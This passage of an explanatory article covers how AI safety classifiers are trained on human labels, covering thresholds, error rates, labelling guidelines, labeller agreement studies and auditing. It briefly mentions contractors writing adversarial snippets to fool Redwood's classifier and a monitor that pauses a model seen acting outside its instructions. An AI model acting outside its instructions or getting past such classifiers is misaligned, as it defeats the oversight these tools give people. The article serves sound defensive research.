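# Training safety classifiers on human labels: instructions, data selection, calibration and limits

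## What a safety classifier is and where human labels enter

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or actions for harm so that the system around it can stop the harmful ones. Chatbot companies use them to check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both together. Comment sections and social networks used the same technique earlier on people's posts.

Many safety classifiers learn from human judgement. A company pays labellers, usually contractors or crowd workers, to read thousands of examples and decide under written instructions which are harmful. The classifier then learns to predict the decision a labeller would make. Developers use it in place of labellers because of cost. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that a team might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not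 at hundreds of millions.

### From score to action

A classifier judges an example, which can be a prompt, a reply, an image, or a reply together with the conversation before it. The choice affects which harms the classifier can detect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that a classifier reading only the chatbot's reply could miss harm that became visible when the reply was read alongside the question. After the team switched to a classifier that reads both together, people hired to attack the system found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the earlier rate per attempt, though the counts are small (13 before, 2 after).

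For each example, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely harmful. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 10% of the examples that score 0.1 are harmful, but many classifiers are poorly calibrated. The operator picks a threshold, and the system treats every example that scores above it as harmful. The operator also chooses how the system responds. The system can refuse the request, cut off the reply, or let the exchange continue and flag it for a person to read. If a model produced the output and can produce another, the system can also discard the first and try again.

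One of the most fully documented cases of training a classifier on bought labels is a story filter built by Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. A language model received three sentences of a story (the prompt) and wrote one more (the completion). The classifier read all four sentences and scored the chance that the completion introduced a physical injury to a character. If the score was too high, the system discarded the completion and generated new ones until one passed. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, set a second condition while the work was under way: people comparing filtered with unfiltered completions should prefer the filtered one about half the time. Without that condition, a filter could reach perfect safety by rejecting nearly everything interesting.

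Redwood had its classifier detect injuries in fan fiction, where a missed injury hurt nobody but stood in for a catastrophe that a future system must never cause. It chose this task because people without special training could recognise a failure and small models could do it tolerably well. Contractors, most of them from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Surge, marked each pair of prompt and completion, which Redwood called a snippet, as injurious, non-injurious or unsure. The training set held 166,210 labelled snippets.

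OpenAI's 2022 moderation model is the other well-documented case. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which scores text for eight categories of sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content. Its training data included samples of OpenAI's user traffic. Outside workers labelled these samples, and OpenAI's auditors checked some of the labels.

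A single threshold sorts every example into yes or no, but newer systems often handle uncertain examples separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. The probe has two thresholds, and only examples that score between them go on to a slower language model that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a better one. Since the first classifier never refuses a request, its false alarms use computing time but don't annoy users, so the operator can set it to flag examples on weak evidence. The action can also depend on the kind of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model (a language model that classifies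 prompts as safe or unsafe) that also outputs the policy category. An operator could then block a clear request for help with a cyberattack and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can pass a harmful example, which is a miss (a false negative), or flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm (a false positive). In a hypothetical case with plausible proportions, 10,000 prompts reach a classifier and 100 of them are harmful.

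| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of harmful examples in the population, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches, 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, 90 out of 288, or 31 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless examples that the classifier flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent.

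Accuracy, the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the table is right 97.9 per cent of the time, but one that flags nothing would be right 99 per cent of the time. Markov and colleagues ran into the same problem when they audited their labellers. So few examples were harmful that a labeller could get those wrong and still agree with the auditor on nearly everything.

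Real base rates can be far below 1 per cent. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats. In a million prompts at the self-harm rate, a classifier with the same 90 per cent recall and 2 per cent false alarm rate as in the table would catch 360 of the 400 harmful prompts, but also flag almost 20,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 31 per cent to under 2, even though the classifier is unchanged. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, which depends on the population the examples came from. Redwood's labellers found injuries in 10 per cent of the training snippets, which the researchers had picked with violence in mind, and in 2.4 per cent of a later set that they drew without such selection.

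Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. The operator can measure the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, by counting, without any labels. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05 per cent on Anthropic's live traffic for their final system, against 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. Since false alarms are a subset of flags, the final system raised them on at most one exchange in 2,000. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search the traffic that the classifier passed for the harmful exchanges it missed.

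### Three jobs for the same labels

Teams building a safety classifier use human labels to train it, to choose its settings, and to measure how often it fails. They normally keep a separate set of examples for each purpose, since a classifier tends to do better on examples it was trained on. Besides its training set, Redwood had a validation set of 102,297 snippets and a test set of 100,033. A validation set is usually used to compare versions of a model. Ziegler and colleagues had the same pool of contractors label all three sets. This is common and convenient, but it makes it easy to overlook that a wrong label does different damage depending on which set it is in.

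In training, the classifier adjusts its internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Scattered mistakes do limited harm. If a tired labeller ticks the wrong box on one snippet, the labels on thousands of similar snippets outweigh it, and the model becomes only slightly less accurate. Consistent mistakes do more harm because they don't cancel out. If every labeller treats an implied death as no injury, the classifier learns to do the same, and more labels from the same people only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Vague instructions fall somewhere in between. Markov and colleagues found that labellers without precise rules relied on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistency interfered with the model's training.

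The reassuring part of that argument doesn't hold for rare harms. At OpenAI's self-harm rate, about four in a random sample of 10,000 prompts would concern self-harm. If labellers wrongly marked one in a hundred harmless prompts as harmful, they would add about a hundred false labels to those four, and the classifier would learn about self-harm mostly from mistakes.

A trained classifier still needs settings, above all a threshold, and a handful of labels can determine where that threshold is set. Suppose a team has 100 harmful examples and wants to catch 99 per cent of them. It lowers the threshold until the classifier misses only one, say at 0.3. Now suppose the labellers had also marked three harmless examples as harmful, and the classifier correctly scores all three near 0.01. The team believes it has 103 harmful examples and can still miss only one, so it lowers the threshold to about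 0.01. The classifier is as good as before, but the system now flags anything even slightly suspicious. If harmful examples are instead labelled harmless, catching them looks like a false alarm, and a team that wants fewer false alarms will raise the threshold and let more harm through.

Builders can avoid some of this by choosing the threshold without harm labels. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several test systems to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Labelling errors don't affect a threshold chosen this way, but the method controls only how often the system interrupts people, not how much harm it misses. Redwood instead used human judgements of quality. Contractors chose the better of two completions, and the researchers took the strictest threshold that left the quality of the stories nearly intact.

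When labels are used to measure a classifier's errors, a wrong label distorts the measurement but doesn't change the classifier. In the earlier table, the classifier correctly passed 9,702 harmless prompts. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless prompt in 200 as harmful, about 49 of those 9,702 will look like misses, and measured recall will fall from 90 per cent to about 61. The same labelling error rate would barely matter in training. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because real misses become rarer while spurious ones stay as common. Redwood therefore had its contractors label each test snippet twice and added a third label wherever the first two disagreed.

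Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the labellers overlook the same ten prompts that the classifier overlooked, measured recall rises to 100 per cent. This is quite likely to happen when the same instructions govern both the training labels and the test labels, because the classifier learns to miss what the labellers missed in training, and the labellers miss the same kinds of prompts when they label the test. Extra labels and tie-breaks do not help, since every labeller is following the same rule. Recall on a human-labelled test therefore measures agreement with the labellers, and it measures how well the classifier detects harm only as far as their instructions captured harm.

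### Where safety classifiers are in use now

Laboratory documents from 2026 describe classifiers running on live traffic, with help for weapons-making and hacking among their main targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. Anything it flags goes to a trained language model, and the results from both determine whether to block it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places classifiers between the model's own refusals and later offline detection, and warns that the safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that covers the model as well as the user. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be acting outside its instructions. It is harder to establish who labelled the data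 behind these systems. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules and on attacks from automated red-teamers, but does not identify who judged the exchanges. Its card mentions crowd workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not link them to the classifiers. Anthropic had a language model grade sampled traffic for some of its measurements of what the classifiers block. Cunningham and colleagues trained their test systems on synthetic data built around a written set of rules, which leaves human labellers a much smaller part than they had at Redwood. OpenAI describes its safeguards section as a public summary of a longer internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers, which limits what outsiders can conclude about how it built its monitors.

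## Defining harm and writing the instructions

A team that wants to keep violence out of stories or harassment out of chats starts with a concern that most people share but would describe differently. Labellers who have never met the researchers or one another must judge thousands of examples and reach the same answers, so someone has to write down what counts as violence or harassment. Most of the work goes into cases that nobody anticipated.

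### Redwood's definition of injury

Ziegler and colleagues needed a definition with several conditions for Redwood's story filter, even though injuries are usually easy to recognise. A labeller should answer yes if, on the most natural reading of the text, the completion introduced a new injury to a living person or animal. If the prompt had already mentioned the injury, the completion had to reveal that it was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the completion and be serious enough to leave a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

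Judging a text by its natural reading lets labellers count an injury that the text implies but never names. Shlegeris gives an example in *Redwood Research's current project*, where a narrator points a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the completion reads "It had the effect that you'd expect." Few readers would doubt what happened, and Shlegeris listed the snippet among his classifier's worst misses at the time. The same condition keeps labellers from imagining harm. A character who slips on a wet floor may have broken a wrist, but if the story carries on without mentioning an injury, the natural reading is that the wrist is fine.

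Fan fiction often includes fights, so a prompt may already describe an injury. Without the condition about new or worse injuries, a labeller could mark every completion in which a wounded character appears, and the filter would reject sentences that add no violence. The condition also covers earlier injuries that the completion is the first to reveal. In one snippet that contractors wrote to fool the classifier, somebody tells the narrator to look at their own hand, the narrator asks what about it, and the completion answers "It's your only one!" The prompt suggested a hurt hand, and the completion reveals that the other one is missing.

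Because of the time limit, labellers don't have to predict the next sentence. If a completion ends with a raised knife, nobody has been injured yet, so the answer is no. Shlegeris's list of misses also includes "I dropped my baby as I ran", which is less clear because the labeller has to infer from the natural reading that the baby hit the ground. The bruise or cut sets a minimum severity that labellers can picture, whereas a word like "minor" would have meant something different to each of them.

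The instructions also had to define who can be injured. Redwood's official rules didn't count damage to skeletons or robots. Labellers asked about vampires, who are undead but otherwise much like humans, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Shlegeris reports these questions but not the answers. The word "living" clearly excludes skeletons, but it's unclear whether it covers a character who is technically dead and still bleeds. Shlegeris also mentions a body of fan fiction whose fighters first appear non-sentient but later turn out to be sentient. A fan of the series might know this, but other labellers couldn't tell from the four sentences they see.

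Redwood cared little which way such rulings went, as long as every labeller followed the same one. The team sent everyone on the task a shared document of edge cases and examples. A filter trained under the rule that robots don't count should pass a scene where someone tears an android apart, and that would count as correct in the test.

Redwood's researchers also defined failure more narrowly than their labellers did. In 2021 they did not count it as a failure when the classifier passed an injury that the story-writing model had not understood either. In Shlegeris's example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion that follows ends with "And they were successful." Smaller language models that continued the story wrote as though nothing had happened to Fil, so Shlegeris did not consider the miss serious. He said he was unsure how to define this exception, or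 whether it was right to make it.

### OpenAI's categories and their harmless counterparts

OpenAI's 2022 moderation model had to handle whatever customers wrote, so OpenAI couldn't choose a harm for convenience. Markov and colleagues divided the harmful text into five categories. Three of these have levels of severity, as well as levels for harmless text that resembles the harmful kind.

| Category | Harmful levels, most severe first | Harmless counterparts |
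|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: erotic, nothing illegal | S0: not erotic, or in a context such as medicine or sex education |
| Hateful | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group's identity; H0.b: hateful words in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
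| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support | None |
| Harassment | May torment or annoy real people, or make harassment likelier | None |

The model gives separate scores for the severity levels S3, H2 and V2 in addition to the five main categories. A call to kill the members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest can have very different consequences, and an operator may want to respond differently. The harmless levels help the labeller with cases such as a news report that quotes a racist speech. A labeller who could only answer "hateful" or "not hateful" would have to weigh the words against their purpose, but the instructions classify such quotations as harmless under H0.b. Markov and colleagues found that subcategories greatly reduced disagreements and doubtful cases.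 Classifiers need these distinctions too, since an early version of the model scored the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

The taxonomy also reflects where and for whom OpenAI wrote it. S2 roughly follows what is illegal in the United States, and much of the data came from American contexts. "I will kill you" counts as violence even though it could be an ordinary line in a thriller, so a fiction site would need different instructions.

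OpenAI kept revising its instructions during labelling. In regular review sessions, the team discussed ambiguous texts and texts that the outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors had labelled differently. It then added clearer definitions and many borderline examples to the instructions. Markov and colleagues call these meetings "calibration sessions", a term unrelated here to calibrated scores. They considered the sessions necessary but report no before-and-after measurement, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the sessions and how much from the original definitions.

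A classifier trained under one set of definitions can look worse when tested under another. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared their model with Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, using a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On OpenAI's own test of hateful content, OpenAI's model scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On "toxic" comments in Jigsaw's dataset, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's model 0.93, although OpenAI had trained on part of Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for toxicity, so the team had to match the two taxonomies approximately. Definitions probably explain only part of the pattern, because the texts also differed and OpenAI's model did better than Perspective on two outside hate speech tests as well.

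### One rule for everyone, or each labeller's own view

Redwood and OpenAI both wanted labellers to apply the company's rule rather than their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labelling. The alternative is descriptive labelling, which asks for each labeller's own view. A descriptive dataset can show which groups find a remark offensive, but it is hard to use for training a classifier to enforce a particular policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that either approach is legitimate, and that the common mistake is to choose neither. If labellers get a loose definition and aren't told to set aside their own opinions, their labels won't represent a policy or the views of a population.

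They tested this by randomly dividing 60 labellers into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

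| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By this measure, labellers who had the short definition agreed no more than those who were giving their personal opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. This suggests that people fill the gaps in a short definition with their own views, even when they are asked about criteria. However, the experiment is small, and Röttger and colleagues trained no classifier on the labels. High agreement also doesn't show that a definition is good, because labellers can apply a bad one consistently.

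Prescriptive labelling states the rule in writing, so others can read and dispute it. But someone must decide whose idea of harm to write down, and Röttger and colleagues warn that people outside the majority may have no part in that decision. Descriptive labelling avoids that choice, but a fair picture of opinion on each post could take dozens or even hundreds of labellers, and it is difficult to tell a minority opinion from a mistake.

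Most projects, even those with a detailed rulebook, record only the label and not the rule behind it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each example. This takes labellers more time, but it would be useful after a review session. If Redwood had changed its rule on vampires, for instance, it could have pulled out only the snippets labelled under that rule.

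### What the labeller is judging

Instructions can ask labellers about facts, such as whether a comment contains an insult, or about violations, such as whether it breaks a forum's rule against personal attacks. If the insult is a joke between friends, the same person could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A company that treats every yes to the first question as a violation would then train a stricter classifier than its own labellers would endorse. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) address this difference in *Judging facts, judging norms* and argue that models meant to judge people need a modified approach to labelling.

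Redwood wanted to filter out completions that contained an injury, so it could ask a factual question: "Was there an injury in the completion?" Harassment is harder to reduce to a question like this. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, split it into three elements and require all of them: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. A request for a convincing bomb threat, however alarming, does not count as harassment because it has no identifiable target. The labeller decides whether each element is present, and the definition then determines the label. This still takes some judgement, since hostile intent is much less of a plain fact than an insult.

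The instructions must also specify how much text the labeller reads and which part of it the label describes. Redwood's labellers read four sentences and judged only the last. In BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, each label covers a question and its answer together. Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco AI Defense, have the whole conversation judged at once, because an attacker can lead a chatbot towards harm over many harmless-looking turns. Human labellers take longer to do this, and a single label for a long conversation doesn't show where the harm occurred.

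A single label can also mix up what the user wanted and what appeared on the screen, so Berlin and Swanda use two. The intent label is positive when somebody tries to cause or obtain harm, and the content label is positive when harmful material appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the user's intent is still harmful. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to coordinate abuse against a real person, the summary may contain harassing content without any harmful intent. An operator with both labels can block the second exchange and only log the first, or do the opposite.

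Labeling intent separately from content requires additional rules. Berlin and Swanda count it as harmful intent when a user pastes in a threat and asks the chatbot to polish it, but they don't count a threat quoted in order to report it as harmful content. OpenAI's H0.b similarly exempts quoted hate speech, but its system has only one label per category, so the same rule has to cover both intent and content.

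### When only the context or the layout changes

Labels depend on what the instructions tell labellers about the writer, as well as on the wording of the rule. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were made explicitly aware that it was in African American English. The tweet was the same, so the labels given without this information had partly reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

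Sap and colleagues also trained classifiers on hate speech corpora, and the classifiers learned this bias. They were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in African American English or by someone who identified as African American. A line about dialect in the instructions may plausibly produce a fairer classifier, but the study did not test this, because it trained the classifiers on the corpora and not on the labels from the dialect experiment. Röttger and colleagues read the study as evidence that such prompts reduce racial bias without eliminating it.

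*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) kept even the context the same and varied only the arrangement of the screens. The team recruited 917 American labellers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All the labellers read a tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language, and they could reopen it at any time. In every layout, three labellers judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

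| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: the whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: the whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

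Labellers using layout D found a quarter more hate speech than those using layout A, with the same tweets and definitions. Layout A produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. It also takes the fewest clicks, so Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice. In D and E, labellers went through a batch of up to 50 tweets twice, and they found less of whichever kind they looked for second. Fatigue may explain some of this. Order also mattered in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which labellers marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second.

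Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested every version on held-out tweets with labels from all five layouts. Average performance varied little. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive examples and the share of negative examples that a classifier gets right, ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech and from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language. The layout affected individual predictions more. On offensive language, the classifier trained on layout A agreed with the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 or more.

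Those figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary dataset. The researchers deliberately included tweets that divided earlier labellers, and with three labels per tweet, some differences between layouts are due to chance. A classifier also did no better when its training and test labels came from the same layout, which suggests that the layouts did not each teach a distinct and consistent rule. For a team that builds a safety classifier, the more immediate danger may be that changing the labelling screen between two rounds of testing can make the base rate appear to rise or fall when the traffic has not changed.

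### Six definitions of the same harm

Companies often define a category of harm in one or two sentences, and different companies give their categories similar names. Berlin and Swanda tested how closely the definitions agree. They took four published definitions, from OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, the AILuminate benchmark and the AEGIS safety taxonomy. They added a paragraph of their own and a much longer document, which they call a constitution. They then had one language model, GPT-5.4, apply all six definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

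For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions produced different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech the range was 3 to 20, and harassment fell in between. The same model applied every definition, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Some of it may be noise, because the model labelled each conversation only once per definition and can label a borderline case differently on different runs. But noise could hardly account for hundreds of disagreements per 1,000 conversations.

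The result is less surprising given how much the crime definitions differ. OpenAI's covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, but excludes anything that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. Llama Guard's includes producing unlicensed firearms. The AEGIS definition extends to confessions of past crimes and to encouraging tobacco or alcohol use. A user's admission of shoplifting would therefore fall under the AEGIS definition but not OpenAI's.

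Much of the disagreement may come from very few questions. Berlin and Swanda count 100 cases out of 392 (255 per 1,000) that are similar to a request to download a copyrighted film for free. None of the five short definitions mentions copyright, while the constitution explicitly covers piracy. A single sentence about copyright could therefore greatly change how often a definition agrees with the others. The same definitions might agree much more often in a sample with less piracy.

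The low figure for hate speech needs similar caution. Berlin and Swanda attribute it to the category's tight boundaries, since most definitions refer to attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so probably few of the conversations contain any, and two definitions can agree on almost all of them simply because neither applies. Accuracy is useless for rare harms for the same reason. Testing whether the definitions really coincide would require applying them to a sample with many borderline cases of hate speech.

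Berlin and Swanda did not train a classifier on these labels, but a team that combined public datasets under the heading "non-violent crime" would be training on contradictory answers to the same requests. A guard model that followed one definition faithfully could also fail a test written under another. Even the paragraph that Berlin and Swanda derived from their own constitution gave substantially different results on crime and harassment than the full document did. They wrote both with the same intentions, but the paragraph left out too many of the rulings.

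### How long a rulebook can usefully be

The obvious remedy is to write more detailed instructions. Cisco's harassment constitution runs to over 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. It began as a public description, a workbook for human labellers and a prompt inside the company's software. These documents contradicted each other on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment, and the team had to debate each contradiction and record a decision.

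One exclusion can have a large effect. The first version of the harassment document exempted political criticism of public figures, which led to a miss rate of 65 per cent on HarmBench. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, which is not what people usually mean by criticism. After several rounds of narrow amendments, the miss rate fell to 48 per cent and the false alarm rate fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent. The numbers of cases are small, but the improvement is encouraging, especially as the team had not used HarmBench to make the amendments.

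Berlin and Swanda also claim that a document this detailed exceeds what a person can hold in working memory. They say labellers reduce it to a few rules of thumb and then follow their intuition. They conclude that language models should do the labelling while people write the rules. They support the memory claim with general psychological research on memory and judgement, but they did not test it directly by giving some labellers a short rulebook and others a long one. Three language models did agree with each other more than labellers who had the full constitution, most clearly on crime, but that result has other possible explanations.

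Many of the human errors came from people who put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, but didn't also mark it as crime. A form with a separate yes-or-no question for each category might prevent that. Others flagged alarming words without checking the required elements. Berlin and Swanda concede that better training would probably reduce these errors, but say the documents change too often to retrain everyone each time. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns the effort of retraining rather than the limits of memory.

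People can also look things up. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, labellers with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those with a short definition. The experiment covered one category and 200 posts, so it doesn't refute Berlin and Swanda's claim about hundreds of lines for every category in a taxonomy. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak, which shows that companies expect people to use such documents but not that people use them accurately. Berlin and Swanda also build the kind of system they recommend, and they chose the comparison. Their claim is plausible for long rulebooks covering many categories, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment that varies the length of the guidelines and keeps the labellers, the screen and the training the same.

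Rules in long rulebooks can also conflict, which a better memory would not fix. When three leading language models applied the constitutions to real chatbot conversations, they still disagreed 191 times. In a sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, most cases were ambiguous, and a different provision of the same document could support each model's answer. For instance, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exemption for education. The constitutions also contain a general instruction on how readily to flag a doubtful case, but the models interpreted that differently too.

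## Hiring, checking and protecting labellers

A team can have its own staff label the data, hire freelancers, pay a vendor to supply and manage people, post the work on an open platform, or recruit specialists. The choice affects the price of a label, how soon the team learns that labellers have misunderstood the instructions, and how many outsiders read the company's data. It also affects the labellers, some of whom spend their working day reading about suicide or child abuse.

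### Five ways to obtain labels

The table shows typical differences, though individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Route | Cost | Control | Speed | Confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | High, since their time is expensive | Close, since they can ask whoever wrote the rules | Slow, because few people are available | Stays inside the company |
| Freelancers | Moderate, plus the team's own time for hiring and checking | Direct contact with each person | Moderate | Reaches many private computers |
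| Managed vendor | Wages plus the vendor's fee | Instructions pass through an intermediary | Fast once a contract is in place | The vendor has access too |
| Open crowd platform | Low | Little training or contact | Fastest | Anyone who takes the task can see it |
| Domain experts | High | Depends on who hires them | Slow, because few people qualify | Depends on who hires them |

Projects often combine several routes. Redwood hired freelancers and a vendor for most of its labelling, but its researchers also labelled snippets when they needed more data or found mistakes. OpenAI used outside workers for labelling and did the auditing in-house. Both reserved their most expensive people for the cases where their judgement mattered most.

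A vendor recruits and pays the labellers, and often supplies the software too. Surge's labellers used Surge's interface instead of the website Redwood had built. The team gave up some control by using a vendor. Ziegler and colleagues report that a miscommunication with their vendor removed the "Unsure" option from the test set. In training, they had treated every "Unsure" as an injury, but the people labelling the test set had to answer yes or no even when they were in doubt. A vendor can also raise useful questions. Surge AI's promotional account of the project describes a fervent debate among its staff over whether violence against a zombie counted, which it didn't quite.

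Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locating Risk* that open platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk are cheap and fast partly because they give workers minimal context and little or no training. Such platforms suit opinion surveys better than labelling that follows a long rulebook. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), crowd raters give their own view on a graded scale, while trained raters follow detailed guidelines and answer "safe" or "unsafe".

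Some labels, such as whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, need expertise that neither group has. Specialists can charge much more. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes Zach Robertson, a computer science doctoral student who earned $100 an hour annotating for OpenAI. He wrote difficult reasoning questions rather than labelling harm, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of an expert safety label. Brokers now recruit many of these specialists. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an AI avatar interviews applicants by video, and the broker Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 per cent of them.

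Each intermediary also adds a place where data can leak. Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Those screenshots could show contractors' work for clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

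For a safety classifier, the confidential material often includes users' private messages. Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI masked potential personal information in its traffic before selecting samples for labelling. Masking protects names and addresses, but a detailed message about someone's life may still identify them. A team that can't accept this risk has to keep the labelling in-house or have outsiders label public or synthetic text, which differs from real use.

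### Redwood's labellers

Redwood recruited over 100 labellers through Upwork, Surge and a Facebook post, but 25 of them produced more than 95 per cent of the labels. Judging by the size of the three main datasets, those 25 averaged roughly 18,000 labels each.

Labellers in a small core like this each judge thousands of snippets, so they get to know the edge cases, and a team can check 25 people's work far more thoroughly than 100 people's. But each of them supplied about 4 per cent of all labels on average. If one misread the rule on animals, for example, they would repeat the mistake consistently across thousands of labels, and the classifier could learn it.

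New labellers had to match Redwood staff's answers on ten gold items, which are examples with an agreed answer. If mistakes occur independently, someone who gets one snippet in ten wrong has a 35 per cent chance of passing, and someone who gets one in twenty wrong has a 60 per cent chance. The test therefore screens out people who have misunderstood the task but passes many who are careless. Ten snippets also can't cover every condition in the definition of injury. Redwood audited a subset of each labeller's later work as well, which could reveal problems the entry test had missed.

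The researchers did not tell labellers where a snippet came from. Some snippets were ordinary story continuations, and others were adversarial examples that contractors had written to fool the classifier. In the training data, 10 per cent of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, compared with 46 per cent of those that contractors wrote without special tools. A labeller who knew that a snippet was adversarial would expect an injury and might read one into an ambiguous sentence.

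Redwood had 89 per cent of its training snippets labelled once and the rest at least twice. On the test set, a more trusted auditor settled disagreements between the two labellers. The labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary snippets, or 0.4 per cent, and on 10.2 per cent of the adversarial ones. The low rate on ordinary snippets is weak evidence that the labellers agreed about injuries, because only 2,447 of those snippets contained one. There was about one disagreement for every six snippets with an injury.

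### Auditing people when harm is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of labellers, as it is of classifiers. If 1 per cent of items are harmful, a labeller who marks everything harmless without reading it will agree with an auditor 99 per cent of the time. A careful labeller who finds every harmful item but also marks 2 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful will agree only 98 per cent of the time. A company that paid bonuses for accuracy would therefore reward the labeller who read nothing, and it might dismiss the careful one.

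Random audits also rarely include informative prompts. At the self-harm rate in OpenAI's traffic, an auditor who rechecked 20 random prompts would find one about self-harm in roughly 1 of every 125 audits.

Markov and colleagues replaced the random audit with a procedure that they repeat for each category of harm:

1. Select ten items at random from those that labellers marked harmful.
2. Select ten more at random from those that the current model scores above 0.5.
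3. Have an auditor label all twenty, and treat the auditor's answers as correct.
4. Calculate the labellers' F1 score on the twenty items.

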